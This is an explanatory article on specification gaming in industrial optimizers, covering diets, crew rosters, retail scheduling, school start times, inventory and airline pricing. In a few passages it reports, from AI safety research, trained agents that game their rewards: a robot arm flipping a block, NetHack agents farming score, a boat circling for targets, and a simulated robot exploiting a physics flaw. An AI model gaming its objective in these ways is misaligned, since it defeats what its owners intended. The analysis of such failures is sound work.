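# Specification gaming in industrial optimization systems classed as low risk

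## What does it mean for an industrial optimizer to game its specification?

Industrial optimizers are programs that search for the decisions that score best on a stated measure. Hospitals and shops use them to plan shifts, retailers to order stock, carriers to route vehicles, and refineries to choose temperatures and flows. Many contain no machine learning. They come from operations research, the mathematical study of planning, and an engineer can usually read their instructions line by line. Their owners still reject some of their results, sometimes even though the program followed its instructions exactly. AI safety researchers call this kind of failure specification gaming when it occurs in trained systems.

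For such software, "low risk" can mean any of three things:

- It falls outside the definition of an AI system in the EU AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence.
- It meets that definition but falls outside the Act's high-risk classes.
- Engineers applying plant safety standards treat its job as a non-safety function.

### The parts of an optimizer

*Diet and Other Input Models*, a textbook chapter (Fourer, Gay and Kernighan, 2003), presents the problem of finding the cheapest combination of eight kinds of precooked dinner that covers a week's need for four vitamins. Prices range from $1.89 a package for macaroni and cheese to $3.19 for beef. The decisions are how many packages of each dinner to buy. The objective, the quantity to minimize, is the total bill. The constraints, which every permitted purchase must meet, are that each vitamin reaches at least 700% of the daily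 requirement and that no number of packages is negative. The model is the table of prices and vitamin contents, plus the assumption that everything scales in proportion, so that forty packages supply forty times the vitamins of one. The objective, constraints and model together make up the specification. The solver is a general-purpose program, with nothing in it about food, that takes all this as input and does the searching.

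The solver's answer is to buy only macaroni and cheese, 46⅔ packages for $88.20. This answer is correct, since it supplies exactly 700% of vitamins A, B1 and B2 and more than twice the required vitamin C. Fourer and his co-authors then add some of what a person would want: between two and ten packages of each dinner, a limit on sodium, and a range for calories. No purchase meets all of those conditions, so they raise the sodium limit from 40,000 to 50,000 milligrams, and the solver finds a mixed diet for $118.06. This diet costs about $30 more because it meets requirements that were missing from the first specification.

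The equations for choosing dinners also describe the blending of gasoline from crude oil derivatives. Fourer and colleagues point out that they describe staffing too, with work schedules in place of dinners, hours of cover on each day in place of vitamins, and the payroll in place of the food bill.

A controller repeatedly measures a plant, the physical process it acts on, and adjusts valves, heaters or motors to keep the process where the operators want it. Some controllers solve an optimization problem at every step. A related kind of system, the learned agent, learns how to choose actions through training. In reinforcement learning, which *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes as repeated trial and error, training pushes the agent toward whatever earns more reward, a numerical score.

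### A definition without intent

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define the term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". One of their examples is a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm flipped the block over instead of stacking it. They attribute this behaviour to the misspecified task, not to a flaw in the learning algorithm. Their use of "specification" covers the training environment as well as the reward.

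The definition must be equally broad for an optimizer, because its data affect the result as much as its objective does. Misspecification is therefore any difference between the specification (objective, constraints and model) and what the owners want or how the world behaves. An optimizer games its specification when it produces a result that scores well on the specification but that the owners would reject.

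An industrial optimizer that games its specification has no motive for doing so. A solver does arithmetic on lists of numbers and stops when it can find no permitted change that improves the total. Its only information about its owners' wishes is what they typed in. Dharna and colleagues make the same point about agents that do learn. In a 2021 contest built on the dungeon game NetHack, many high-scoring agents stayed in the early levels killing monsters and never pursued the quest that wins the game, because their training had rewarded game score. Dharna and colleagues write that the agents "did not know that this behavior was undesirable".

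### Dantzig's diet

The classic case involves George Dantzig, who in 1947 developed the simplex algorithm, the standard method for solving linear programs. These are problems like the dinner example, where the objective and every constraint are weighted sums of the decisions. In the early 1950s Dantzig moved to the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, and his doctor told him to lose weight. He described what followed in "The Diet Problem", a 1990 essay in the journal *Interfaces*. *When George Dantzig Optimized His Personal Diet Problem* (2025), a post on the blog Conversable Economist, quotes the essay at length.

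Dantzig cared about hunger rather than cost, so he set out to maximize the feeling of fullness on fewer than 1,500 calories a day. Nobody had a table of fullness, so he needed a proxy, a measurable quantity to optimize in place of the real aim. After much thought, he chose the weight of a food minus the weight of its water. He entered data on more than 500 foods into RAND's IBM 701 computer and told his wife, Anne, to serve whatever diet it produced, starting with supper.

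The first diet was odd but edible, apart from 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig's data source listed vinegar as a weak acid with a water content of zero, so all 500 gallons, nearly two tonnes, counted as solid, filling food. He does not explain how this met the calorie limit, but the table must have listed vinegar at three calories a gallon or fewer. He decided that vinegar wasn't a food and removed it, rather than correcting the water figure.

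The next day's diet included 200 bouillon cubes. Dantzig tried four of them in a cup of hot water and spat it out. His doctor told him that the nutritional requirements he had used set no upper limit on salt because most people had enough sense not to eat too much of it. Dantzig capped the cubes at three a day, and by his account this was how upper bounds on variables entered linear programming.

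The next menu included two pounds of bran a day. Anne doubted he would make it to the hospital if he ate that much, so they capped the bran. The menu after that was almost identical, but it replaced the bran with two pounds of blackstrap molasses. Anne then put him on her own diet, which used some good ideas from the computer's menus, and he lost 22 pounds.

This recollection dates from nearly forty years later, and the quantities may be exaggerated. The textbook chapter *Optimized Diet* gives the vinegar as several litres and says only that the truth of the story is "not entirely out of the question". The effect is easy to reproduce even if the story is false. One problem in the chapter is to find the cheapest way to bring a canteen's dishes up to standard on vitamins and fibre, using carrots, cabbage or a stock of pickled cucumbers that probably can't be sold. The optimal solution includes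 290 grams of pickles per dish.

The molasses is the most useful part of the story. The vinegar solution came from a wrong number and the bouillon solution from a missing limit, and Dantzig's repairs fixed both errors. Capping the bran did not fix the underlying problem, which was that the objective rewarded dry weight rather than fullness. The next solution therefore relied on molasses, the next-best source of dry weight in the table.

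### Why the answer sits at a corner

In a linear program, the permitted decisions form a region with flat sides and sharp corners. If the problem has a finite optimum, at least one corner attains it (Rajgopal, 2020, lecture notes). A University of Cambridge handout gives a short proof. Suppose the best point is not a corner. Then there is some direction in which one can step a little way forward or back without breaking a constraint. Because the objective is linear, if one of these steps lowered the score, the other would raise it by the same amount. No step can beat the best point, so neither step changes the score. One can therefore keep moving in that direction without changing the score until a constraint blocks the way, then repeat with another free direction until none is left, which happens only at a corner. The simplex algorithm uses this fact by starting at one corner, moving repeatedly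 to a better neighbour, and stopping when no neighbour is better.

Rajgopal gives a two-variable example:

Maximize 20x₁ + 10x₂ subject to x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 120, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 90, x₁ ≤ 70, x₂ ≤ 50, and x₁, x₂ ≥ 0.

The region has six corners, and the best is x₁ = 70, x₂ = 20, with a score of 1,600. Suppose the limit x₁ ≤ 70 represented something the owners cared about, such as the number of hours a machine can run before it overheats, and whoever wrote the program forgot to include it. The optimum then moves to x₁ = 90, x₂ = 0, and the score rises to 1,800. The omission accounts for the entire apparent gain of 200 and for x₂ falling to zero.

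Corners also explain why the diets are so lopsided. With four vitamin requirements, a corner of the original dinner problem includes at most four of the eight dinners, whatever the prices. Only further constraints can add variety, and even then the diet is not moderate. In the $118.06 diet, six of the eight dinners are exactly at their minimum of two packages or their maximum of ten, and sodium and vitamin B2 are exactly at their limits.

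AI safety writers often repeat a point that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). He wrote that when an objective depends on only some of the variables, the optimizer "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". This happens when using up a quantity that the specification ignores, or adding more of it, improves the score. Salt went to an extreme because it was in the cubes that added dry weight.

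Many industrial problems are not linear. A curved objective can have its best point inside the feasible region, and decisions that must be whole numbers need other search methods, so the corner theorem does not apply directly, but the economic reasoning behind it still applies. If the objective does not penalize using something and the constraints do not limit it, the optimizer can use any amount without worsening its score.

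### Four places where a specification can be wrong

The objective can measure the wrong thing, as dry weight did, or only part of the right thing. An incomplete objective does no harm to someone who remembers that it is incomplete. In 1945, the economist George Stigler calculated a least-cost diet and found that professional dieticians' low-cost diets were two or three times as expensive because they allowed for taste, variety and prestige. He knew that his calculation ignored these factors and wrote that "no one recommends these diets for anyone" (quoted in Conversable Economist).

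Missing constraints seem to be the usual problem. Lawless, Schoeffer and Udell (2025), in *It Was a Magical Box*, interviewed 15 developers of optimization models in the United States, all with at least one completed real-world project and six of them PhD students. A transportation analyst with more than a decade's experience said that "99% of the time, something was not included in the model" from the customer's point of view. That is one person's impression, not a count, but others described much the same routine, in which the developer shows the client a plan and the client responds with a rule that nobody had mentioned. If that is typical, clients catch most specification gaming when they review a plan, before the system runs anything, and the cases that reach operation are the ones where nobody looked at the plan critically or the fault was hard to see.

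In *Optimization Tradecraft*, Brown and Rosenthal (2008) draw on hundreds of projects for business and government. One of their first rules is to put bounds on every decision, because a solver gives no warning that its data are wrong or its model incomplete. They suggest crude checks, such as using the model to calculate how many cars could be built with all the steel the world produced this year. If the answer is 2.1 or 10 trillion, either the data or the steel constraint is wrong.

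Errors in the model and its data affect the result unequally, because the search favors options that look better than they are and passes over those that look worse. The table understated the water in vinegar, which put vinegar in the diet. If it had overstated the water in spinach by as much, the diet would have had less spinach, and nobody would have noticed. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the effect occurs even when the estimates are unbiased. If one estimates the value of many options, with errors as likely to be high as low, and picks the highest estimate, the pick will on average turn out worse than its estimate, because a high estimate tends to reflect both good value and an error in the option's favor.

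In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) show how far an estimated benefit can exceed the real one. They simulated a real problem, assigning refugees to cities so that as many as possible find work, but designed the simulation so that no assignment could beat a random one. They then fitted a predictive model to the simulated records, optimized against it, and estimated the benefit with the usual model-based method. The estimated gain was around 60%. Published estimates for the real problem range from 22% to 75%. The usual safeguards, such as an accurate model or separate samples for choosing and evaluating the policy, did not remove the effect. An optimizer makes decisions unlike those in the historical records, and a model that is accurate on the records can be wrong about these new decisions.

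The experiment does not show that the real refugee programs fail. In response to the criticism, one of the teams behind them has estimated its gains without relying on a predictive model. In the simulation, the optimized assignments were no worse than random ones, so an owner would reject the promised benefit more than the assignments.

A simple inequality in *Actionable Organizational States and Decision Complexity* (2026) separates the model's share of the trouble from the solver's. Let ε be the largest error in the model's estimate of any permitted plan's value, and let δ be the amount by which the solver falls short of the highest estimated value. Then

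loss ≤ 2ε + δ,

where the loss is the difference in true expected value between the best plan and the chosen one. The ε appears twice because the model may overrate the chosen plan and underrate the best one at the same time. A better solver reduces δ and leaves ε alone. Brown and Rosenthal reckoned that in the fifteen years before 2008 solvers for linear and whole-number problems had become at least 10,000 times faster, quite apart from faster computers. All of that progress went into δ. It may even have made some failures more likely, if Krakovna and colleagues are right that a strong search can find an intricate exploit that a weaker one would have missed.

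Last, the specification can leave out feedback, the effect of a system's decisions on the data it later receives. Designers commonly assume that a system's actions cannot alter its own specification. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a traffic optimizer that does this by nudging its users toward destinations that are easier to reach, so that their preferences become easier to satisfy. Industrial cases can be more ordinary, as when a shop stops stocking an item, records no sales of it, and feeds those zeros into the next forecast as if they showed a lack of demand. Each plan is reasonable given the data it started from, so this kind of error is hard to catch by inspecting any one plan.

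These places overlap, and a single failure may be fixable in several of them. Dantzig had a data error and fixed it by changing the list of permitted foods. Dharna and colleagues make a similar point about a boat-racing game in which an agent circled a lagoon, hitting targets that kept reappearing, and never finished the race. The reward looked sensible until one saw where the targets were, so nobody could have judged it without looking at the course.

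### A test for cases

A result counts as specification gaming if it meets all of these conditions:

1. The solver returned what the specification asked for. The result satisfies the constraints as written and scores well on the objective as written.
2. The search favoured the result because of a gap in the specification. If someone closed the gap and ran the solver again, it would choose something else.
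3. The owners would reject the result for a reason that the specification left out.

The vinegar and the bouillon cubes both meet them all. Industry reports seldom include the rerun that would show whether the gap explains the result, so readers have to judge that from the mechanism.

A software fault is not specification gaming, because the solver did not return what the specification asked for. The developers whom Lawless and colleagues interviewed check separately whether the model captures the real problem and whether the code carries out the model as written. The printout for the macaroni diet contains a harmless software fault, a purchase of about minus 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ packages of spaghetti. This is a rounding error that strictly breaks the rule against negative amounts. The distinction is less clear when the bug is in how the model represents the world. Krakovna and colleagues describe a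 simulated robot that hooked its legs together and slid along the ground by exploiting a flaw in the simulator. They count this as specification gaming on the grounds that the designers' false assumption about the physics was part of the task they had set. By the same reasoning, a wrong formula in a plant model counts if the search exploits it.

Bad data leads to specification gaming only when the search picks out the error over better alternatives. If a forecast is 20% too low for every product, the warehouse will run short however the solver arranges the orders, so the shortage is not gaming. In the vinegar case, the search picked out the error from among more than 500 foods.

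People game targets too. Goodhart's law, from economics, holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. A driver who meets a quota by marking parcels as delivered before reaching the door knows what the quota is for and evades it. This is a failure of management, even when an optimizer set the quota.

The owners' rejection is the condition most open to argument. A surprising plan may be a good one, and Krakovna and colleagues admit that they have no objective way to tell an ingenious solution from a degenerate one. The best evidence of rejection is what the owners did next, such as withdrawing the plan, overriding it by hand or adding a constraint. Because the test depends on the owners' judgment, a roster that exhausts the staff but satisfies management is not specification gaming, though it may do real harm.

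## What have scheduling optimizers got wrong?

Workers seldom write the specification for their own schedules, and a roster that makes them miserable may suit their employer, at least until they strike or resign. The employer's response to the complaints is therefore important evidence of whether the optimizer got the schedule wrong.

### Train crews in the Netherlands

NS Reizigers, the main Dutch passenger railway, employed more than 6,500 drivers and conductors at 29 depots in the early 2000s. Its planners used an optimizer called TURNI to build duties, each of which was one person's work for one day. In June 2001 the company introduced new duty rules that became notorious as the "Church Circles". Abbink, Fischetti and colleagues (2004) describe these events in *Reinventing Crew Scheduling at Netherlands Railways*. Several of them worked for the railway or for the firms that supplied its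 software and advice.

Management wanted trains to run on time. When a driver arrives late, the next train they are due to drive also leaves late, and the delay spreads. Under the Church Circles, crews worked on fewer routes and, in principle, changed trains only at their meal break.

TURNI chooses from a huge pool of possible duties. Let x(d) be 1 if the plan includes duty d and 0 if it does not. The problem is then:

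Minimize Σ cost(d)·x(d), subject to (i) at least one chosen duty covering each trip, and (ii) Σ b(r,d)·x(d) ≤ u(r) for each additional rule r.

The costs mainly reflect the number of duties, so the objective is roughly to run the timetable with as few working days as possible. On a typical Tuesday the drivers' problem had 14,678 trips, and TURNI covered them with 965 duties after almost 15 hours of computing.

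Neither the objective nor the Church Circles rules gave any weight to variety. The drivers and conductors learned the details early in 2001 and went on strike for several days. Their main complaint was monotony. Conductors also objected that a few depots now had to deal with most of the aggressive passengers. The depot in The Hague, for example, staffed the whole line through Zoetermeer, where aggression was common. An agreement in April let the Church Circles start on time but gave the Works Council, which represents employees inside the company, the right to design an alternative. If management rejected the alternative, the dispute would go to binding arbitration.

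TURNI produced the Church Circles duties, but they were monotonous because of a rule that kept crews on a few lines. Duties drawn up by hand under that rule would also have been repetitive, and would probably have provoked the same strikes. The specification was wrong because it left out things the railway turned out to need, but that alone is not specification gaming. It is also doubtful that the owners rejected the result, since management went ahead after the strikes.

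The Works Council hired outside consultants, who talked with 700 employees and then invited 300, picked at random, to a series of two-day conferences. Meanwhile analysts ran TURNI hundreds of times, turning the preferences from each conference into parameters and bringing the results back for discussion. In May 2002 the Works Council chose a set of rules called "Sharing Sweet and Sour". The sweet was mainly varied routes and Intercity trains, and the sour was old rolling stock and lines with aggressive passengers.

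These preferences went into the specification as numbers. Each depot had a minimum number of routes and a maximum share of work on the aggressive lines, and there were limits on how far the depots could differ. For variety within a duty, the designers defined a ratio:

repetition = routes worked in the duty ÷ different routes worked in the duty

A driver who travels the same route eight times scores 8, while one who makes eight journeys over four different routes scores 2. The average had to stay below 2.7 for the whole railway and below 3.0 at each depot. A limit on an average can be written as a linear constraint by subtracting the limit from each duty's score and requiring the differences for the chosen duties to add up to no more than zero.

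The search can also exploit a limit on an average. Nine duties that score 2 and one that scores 8 average 2.6, so a plan can still include a duty with eight journeys on one line if this saves a duty elsewhere. There is no sign that this caused trouble. Abbink and colleagues report complaints only from traffic controllers, who found the more complex duties harder to rebuild after a severe disruption.

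The new rules took effect in December 2002. In the 2004 timetable the amount of work rose by 3.2% but the number of duties by only 1.2%, a saving of about 2%, or more than $7 million a year. Management gave up a little over $2 million of this to make the schedules more acceptable, which left $4.8 million, or 1.2%. These savings are measured against 2003, when the new rules already applied, so they do not show whether Sharing Sweet and Sour cost more or less than the Church Circles. The Church Circles were meant to improve punctuality, but it rose from about 80% to about 85% after the railway dropped them, partly because of new trains and better track maintenance.

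### Shifts in shops and cafés

Starbucks scheduled its baristas with software from Kronos, which used sales patterns and other data to work out which baristas each café needed and when. Jannette Navarro, a barista and single mother in San Diego, rarely learned her hours more than three days before the working week began. *Working Anything but 9 to 5* (The New York Times, 2014) describes a Fourth of July weekend when Starbucks scheduled her to work until 11 p.m. on Friday, then start at 4 a.m. on Saturday and 5 a.m. on Sunday. Retail workers call closing at night and opening the next morning "clopening".

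A very simple optimizer can produce a "clopening", in which one person closes at night and opens the next morning. Suppose it minimizes the wage bill while scheduling enough people in every quarter of an hour to serve the forecast customers, and nobody at times when they have said they are unavailable. A café needs one person to close on Friday and one to open on Saturday, and two baristas on the same pay are available for both shifts. There are four ways to fill the shifts, all at the same cost, and two of them give both shifts to one person. The optimizer may choose either of those two, because nothing in its specification excludes or penalizes them. A rule requiring eleven hours between shifts would exclude them without raising the wage bill. In a real café with few people available early and late, the same rule might mean paying for more hours. An optimizer without the rule would then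 choose a schedule with clopenings because it costs less.

Short notice has a different cause, since people decide when to publish a schedule. Waiting generally improves the sales forecast, and an objective that counts only wages ignores the notice that staff lose. Chains often tied managers' pay to staffing efficiency, which gave managers a reason to publish late and to send people home when sales slowed. Some of the precision in these schedules was illusory. Starbucks planned in 15-minute steps, but according to UNC Kenan-Flagler Business School's *Optimizing work schedules*, even the most advanced systems are wrong at least as often as they are right over such short intervals.

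The day after the article appeared, Hill (2014), in *Starbucks brews changes to its scheduling algorithm*, reported that the company had promised to post hours a week ahead and make its software more flexible, which suggested that it rejected the old rosters. But a survey of Starbucks workers in the Center for Popular Democracy's *The Grind* (2015) found that the company was not keeping its commitments and still put cutting labour costs first. The Center campaigns on scheduling and is hardly neutral, but if its findings are right, Starbucks objected to the publicity more than to the rosters, and Navarro's weekend shifts harmed her but were not specification gaming.

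### The Gap experiment

The clothing chain Gap let researchers test whether such rosters are bad for the employer as well. Its head office set each store's weekly hours from a sales forecast, and its software divided those hours among the sales associates according to their stated availability. The schedules changed from day to day and week to week. If a store went over its hours, the whole district received an email with that store highlighted in red.

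Williams, Lambert and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales*, ran a randomized experiment in 28 Gap stores around San Francisco and Chicago from November 2015 to August 2016. They assigned 25 stores at random and kept three pilot stores in the treatment group, which made 19 treatment stores and nine controls. Shortly before, Gap had told all its US stores to publish schedules two weeks ahead and had changed the software so that managers could not enter on-call shifts, which a store can cancel a few hours before they start. Both groups followed these rules, so the experiment did not measure the value of longer notice. The treatment stores added five things:

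- a phone app for swapping shifts;
- standard start and end times;
- more regular days and times for each associate;
- a loose promise of at least 20 hours a week for a core of part-timers;
- extra staff in 13 of the stores, at times when the sales data suggested that they would bring in more business.

The software kept generating schedules as before, but managers carrying out the changes overrode part or all of them more than half the time.

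Williams and colleagues estimated that median sales rose by 7% and sales per hour of labour by 5%. The journal version, *Doing Well by Doing Good* (Kesavan, Lambert and colleagues, 2022), put the productivity gain at 5.1%, from a 3.3% rise in sales and a 1.8% fall in labour. It compared stores by their original group, however faithfully managers carried out the changes. The productivity estimate barely changed but the sales estimate more than halved, so 3.3% is the safer figure to quote for sales.

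These are large effects for a small change in the schedules. At best, an associate's shifts had a 66% probability of falling at the same time of day in treatment stores, compared with 62% in the controls. Other parts of the package may account for some of the effects. Gap spent about $31,200 on extra staff, which pays for roughly 3,100 hours at ten dollars an hour. At the stores' average of $125 in sales an hour, those hours would bring in just under $400,000. Williams and colleagues credited the whole package with $2.9 million, so the extra staff can't explain most of that unless they sold far more than average. The extra staff could explain a larger share of the smaller gain in the journal version.

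The usual objective probably failed Gap by its own measure, sales per hour of labour. The scheduling process took the sales forecast as fixed and tried to cover it within the hours allowed, but sales depended partly on the roster. Managers said that associates with regular shifts knew where the stock was, and arrived on time more often because they caught the same bus every day. Experienced staff stayed longer, although overall turnover did not change. Managers also saved time. One in a medium-sized store used to need three or four hours to write a schedule and now needed an hour and a half. Hours of labour, which are easier to count than these effects, became a proxy for profit.

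Gap's schedules also created a feedback loop. Because the company offered mostly short, irregular hours, its part-timers took other work, and 49% of those who answered the survey had a second job. This made them unavailable when the store needed them, so managers looked for more part-timers. The software took each person's availability as given, although earlier schedules had helped to reduce it.

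Still, much of the disorder at Gap had little to do with the optimizer. Changes in customer traffic explained only 30% of the variation in weekly payroll hours. Managers blamed head office for much of the rest, especially late changes to promotions and deliveries. One manager expected 250 boxes and received 11. Another had four days' notice of a visit by senior executives and added 100 to 150 hours to prepare. Surprises like these would have disrupted any schedule, so the disruption they caused is not specification gaming.

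Nobody reran the software with a penalty for irregular shifts and compared the new schedules with the old, so the experiment tested a package of management practices against business as usual. Belk, a department-store chain, had a similar result. Its gross profits rose by 2% in the few months after people began overriding about half of the automated schedules, according to UNC Kenan-Flagler Business School, whose summary mentions no control group. There is good evidence that Gap's specification left out something valuable, but weaker evidence that the search made the omission worse.

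### School start times in Boston

Many school districts stagger their start times so that one bus can serve several schools in a morning. Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin (2019) explain in *From School Buses to Start Times* that changing one school's start time can therefore change the cost of buses at others. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, they built the optimizer that Boston used in 2017 to plan new start times for all its public schools.

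Joi Ito of the MIT Media Lab lists the district's aims in *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*. The district wanted teenagers to start later, because early starts may harm their health, and young children to get home before dark. It also wanted to give priority to special education and to correct unfair start times that mostly affected lower-income families. It had to do all this within the existing transport budget, and to reduce that budget if possible.

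The plan did well by those aims. It would have raised the share of high schools starting after 8 a.m. from 27% to 94%. But it would also have moved the start times of 17 schools, mostly for younger children, at least two hours earlier, and those of five others at least two hours later. WBUR's *After BPS Reschedules School Start Times By Computer, Parents Push Back* (2017) gives these figures and the families' objections. One elementary school's day would have ended at 1:55 p.m. instead of 4:10, and working parents faced thousands of dollars in extra after-school care. A petition had more than 4,500 signatures within three days. The district withdrew the new times about two weeks after announcing them. Superintendent Tommy Chang wrote that the changes had "caused a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended", in a letter quoted in GBH's *Boston Public Schools Reverses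 Decision to Change Start Times* (2017).

Ito thinks the trouble was a conflict over values. After he signed an op-ed against the plan, the MIT team showed him a photograph of the protesters, nearly all of them white, in a school system where white families made up about 15%. He came to believe the new times were better for most people and that families with good start times had fought to keep them. The Boston Globe's *Computers can solve your problem. You may not like the answer* (2018) similarly called the dispute "a fundamentally human conflict". But the opposition was broader than the photograph suggests. Metro's *Boston Public Schools will not implement new school start times* reported that the Boston branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organization, was among the groups that said the changes would disproportionately harm families of color.

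The stronger evidence for Ito's view is what officials knew beforehand. The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019) quotes the school system as stating that, to meet its equity and health aims, some schools "must shift earlier or later by two hours or more". Officials also acknowledged that moving elementary schools earlier kept down the cost of starting high schools later. An optimizer has not gamed its specification if its owners understood the trade-off and chose it, even if they later gave way to protests.

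Other evidence does suggest a gap in the specification. Many of the parents who protested supported later start times for high schools and objected only to the size of the change at their own school. Ito concedes that the designers could have added constraints to prevent outliers such as a school day ending at 1:30 p.m. The Henderson School teaches children with and without disabilities together from kindergarten through high school. The district had promised exceptions for schools with many medically fragile pupils, and it wanted high schools to start later. The Henderson met both criteria, yet its start moved from 8:30 to 7:15. One pupil there, a three-year-old with a feeding tube and a history of lung disease, already needed almost two hours to get out of the house. The district defended the new times in general terms but did not explain the Henderson's.

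Both readings are partly right. Moving younger children earlier so that high schools could start later was an open choice between values. The result at the Henderson looks much more like the effect of a missing or badly written constraint, and the most extreme changes elsewhere may have had the same cause. One could test this by limiting every school's change to, say, an hour and solving again. If the cost of buses barely rose, the large changes were an oversight. If it rose steeply, they were needed to carry out the policy without spending much more on buses, and the city would still have had to decide who should bear them.

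*Let's Have a Conversation* (2026), a study of interactive optimization, attributes the failure in Boston to stakeholders feeling excluded from the process. It contrasts this with San Francisco, where researchers built tools that let parents, principals and transport staff explore the possible schedules themselves. Boston did hold meetings and run a survey that drew more than 10,000 responses, but a survey about preferred times does not show parents how those preferences would affect a particular school. The Dutch train crews, by contrast, saw the consequences of each set of rules while they could still change the rules.

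### Testing a schedule by simulation

Consultation helps less when the specification misdescribes how the work unfolds. Patricia Randall gives an example in *Supply Chain and Manufacturing* (2018), an article from INFORMS, the professional society for operations research. A transportation company installed an optimizer to assign work in real time at a large facility. It caused chaos, and managers promptly switched it off when they realized that it did not properly account for dependencies between tasks. It is uncertain whether this was specification gaming, because the model left out so much that any assignment of the work might have failed.

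Randall recommends connecting the optimizer to a simulation of the site before it goes live. The simulation adds random delays and breakdowns, then sends the new state of the site back to the optimizer, which plans again. It can also have simulated workers depart from the plan, for instance by parking a trailer in the wrong place. This tests many successive decisions, whereas a manager checking a spreadsheet sees only one plan at a time.

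Such a test can catch the problem in her example from small-batch manufacturing, where a process has to start within a certain window and the product will expire if it waits until the next day. If the optimizer's model treats every duration as exact, it rates a start in the last few minutes of the window as highly as an earlier one, and the search will choose the late start whenever that helps the rest of the schedule. On the factory floor, a short delay to the previous step then ruins the batch. Adding lead time to the model fixes this.

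Such tests share a weakness with the optimizer, because people must decide what to include in both. A simulation of Boston's buses would have shown late arrivals, but it would have shown the cost of after-school care only if someone had thought to add it. Randall suggests letting the people who will use the schedule watch the simulation and judge what is hard to quantify. She also warns that simulations can be costly, and that choosing what to leave out is often "more art than science".

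## What have inventory optimizers got wrong?

Unlike a weekly roster, an inventory plan leaves behind stock that the next plan starts with. An inventory optimizer whose specification stops at the end of the month can therefore score well by making the next month's results worse. The feedback described earlier can also distort its data, because a shop can record sales only of items it has offered.

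### The last weeks of the plan

Suppose a shop sells 100 units of a product each week, buying them at $6 and selling them at $10. Deliveries arrive two weeks after the order. The shop has 200 units in stock, and its optimizer plans four weeks of orders to maximize revenue minus costs. The optimizer orders 100 units in week one, which arrive for week three, and 100 in week two, which arrive for week four. Anything ordered in weeks three and four would arrive after the plan ends. Two more orders of 100 would cost $1,200 and add no revenue that the objective counts, so the optimizer improves its score by $1,200 by leaving them out. If the shop carries out the whole plan and runs the optimizer again in week five, the next delivery comes in week seven. The shop has nothing to sell in weeks five and six and loses $800 of margin.

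Because the case is invented, anyone can easily test it for specification gaming by rerunning it. A six-week plan includes the missing orders for weeks three and four, but it has no orders in weeks five and six. If the shop still carries out the whole plan, making it longer only postpones the problem.

The obvious repair is to value any stock that is on the shelf or on order when the plan ends. The value per unit has to fall as stock builds up, for example from $7 for each of the first 200 units to nothing for the rest. If every unit is worth $5, late orders still lose a dollar a unit and the optimizer places none, whereas at $7 they gain a dollar a unit and it orders as much as the supplier or the warehouse will allow.

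A minimum final stock avoids the need to choose a price, but it can still leave the shelf empty if it counts units on order. If 200 units must be on the shelf or on order at the end of week four, the optimizer can order all 200 that week, leaving the shelf empty until they arrive in week six. This is the cheapest way to meet the rule if the objective includes interest on the money spent. Requiring all 200 units to be on the shelf would prevent this, but the shop would have to store them for a week or two longer than it needs to.

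Most of the difficulty disappears if the shop plans several weeks ahead, places only the first week's orders, and plans again the following week, because it never reaches the empty weeks at the end of each plan. The plan must still be longer than the lead time. With a two-week plan and a two-week lead time, every order arrives too late to count, so the optimizer never orders anything, however often the shop reruns it. If each delivery has a fixed charge, the plan should be longer still, because a short one leaves out some of the savings from ordering in bulk.

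### Airline seats

An airline's stock is the seats on a flight, and an unsold seat is worthless after take-off. Airlines sell similar seats at several fares and hold some back for people who will pay more. The number held back is the protection level. The usual method for choosing it with two fares is Littlewood's rule, which dates from 1972. The airline holds back another seat as long as the high fare, multiplied by the chance of selling that seat at the high fare, exceeds the low fare. If f₁ is the high fare and f₂ the low one, the protection level ℓ satisfies:

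P(high-fare demand ≤ ℓ) = 1 − f₂/f₁

The rule assumes that each fare has its own customers. *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2006) examines what happens when this is false and the airline keeps updating its forecast from its own sales. In the spiral-down effect, high-fare sales, protection levels and revenue can all fall from one flight to the next.

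Suppose a plane has 100 seats and fares of $200 and $100. Eighty customers want a seat on each flight. All of them would pay $200, but they buy at $100 while that fare is on offer. The airline uses a very crude forecast and reserves as many seats for the $200 fare as it sold at that fare on the last flight. It starts by reserving 50.

| Flight | Seats protected | Sold at $100 | Sold at $200 | Revenue |
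|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 30 | $11,000 |
| 2 | 30 | 70 | 10 | $9,000 |
| 3 | 10 | 80 | 0 | $8,000 |
| 4 | 0 | 80 | 0 | $8,000 |

If the airline kept the low fare closed, every flight would bring in $16,000. The protection level drops by 20 at a time because the plane has 20 more seats than customers, and all the empty seats are protected ones. Starting with the low fare closed would only delay the decline, with revenue falling by $2,000 a flight from $16,000 on the first to $8,000 on the fifth.

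By the fourth flight, the forecast correctly predicts no sales at $200, but the sales records don't show that all 80 passengers would have paid that much. The error is in the model, which counts each low-fare sale as $100 gained when it replaces a sale at $200. The model overvalues low-fare seats, so the search offers more of them.

### The conditions for a spiral

Cooper and his co-authors proved a version of this result for a more sensible forecast. Eijken (2009), in *The Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management*, a student thesis, restates it with these conditions:

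- Every customer would pay either fare, and buys the cheaper one if it is available.
- The same number of customers wants every flight, and it is smaller than the number of seats.
- The airline counts everyone who tries to buy after the low fare has closed, including anyone it turns away.
- The airline applies Littlewood's rule to the whole record of these counts, giving each past flight equal weight.

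The protection level then never rises, and after a finite number of flights it reaches zero and stays there. Missing data cannot be the cause, because this airline counts even the people it turns away. The outcome depends on the number of customers. If there are exactly as many customers as seats, the protection level stays where it started, and if there are more, it climbs until the low fare closes, which is what the airline should want.

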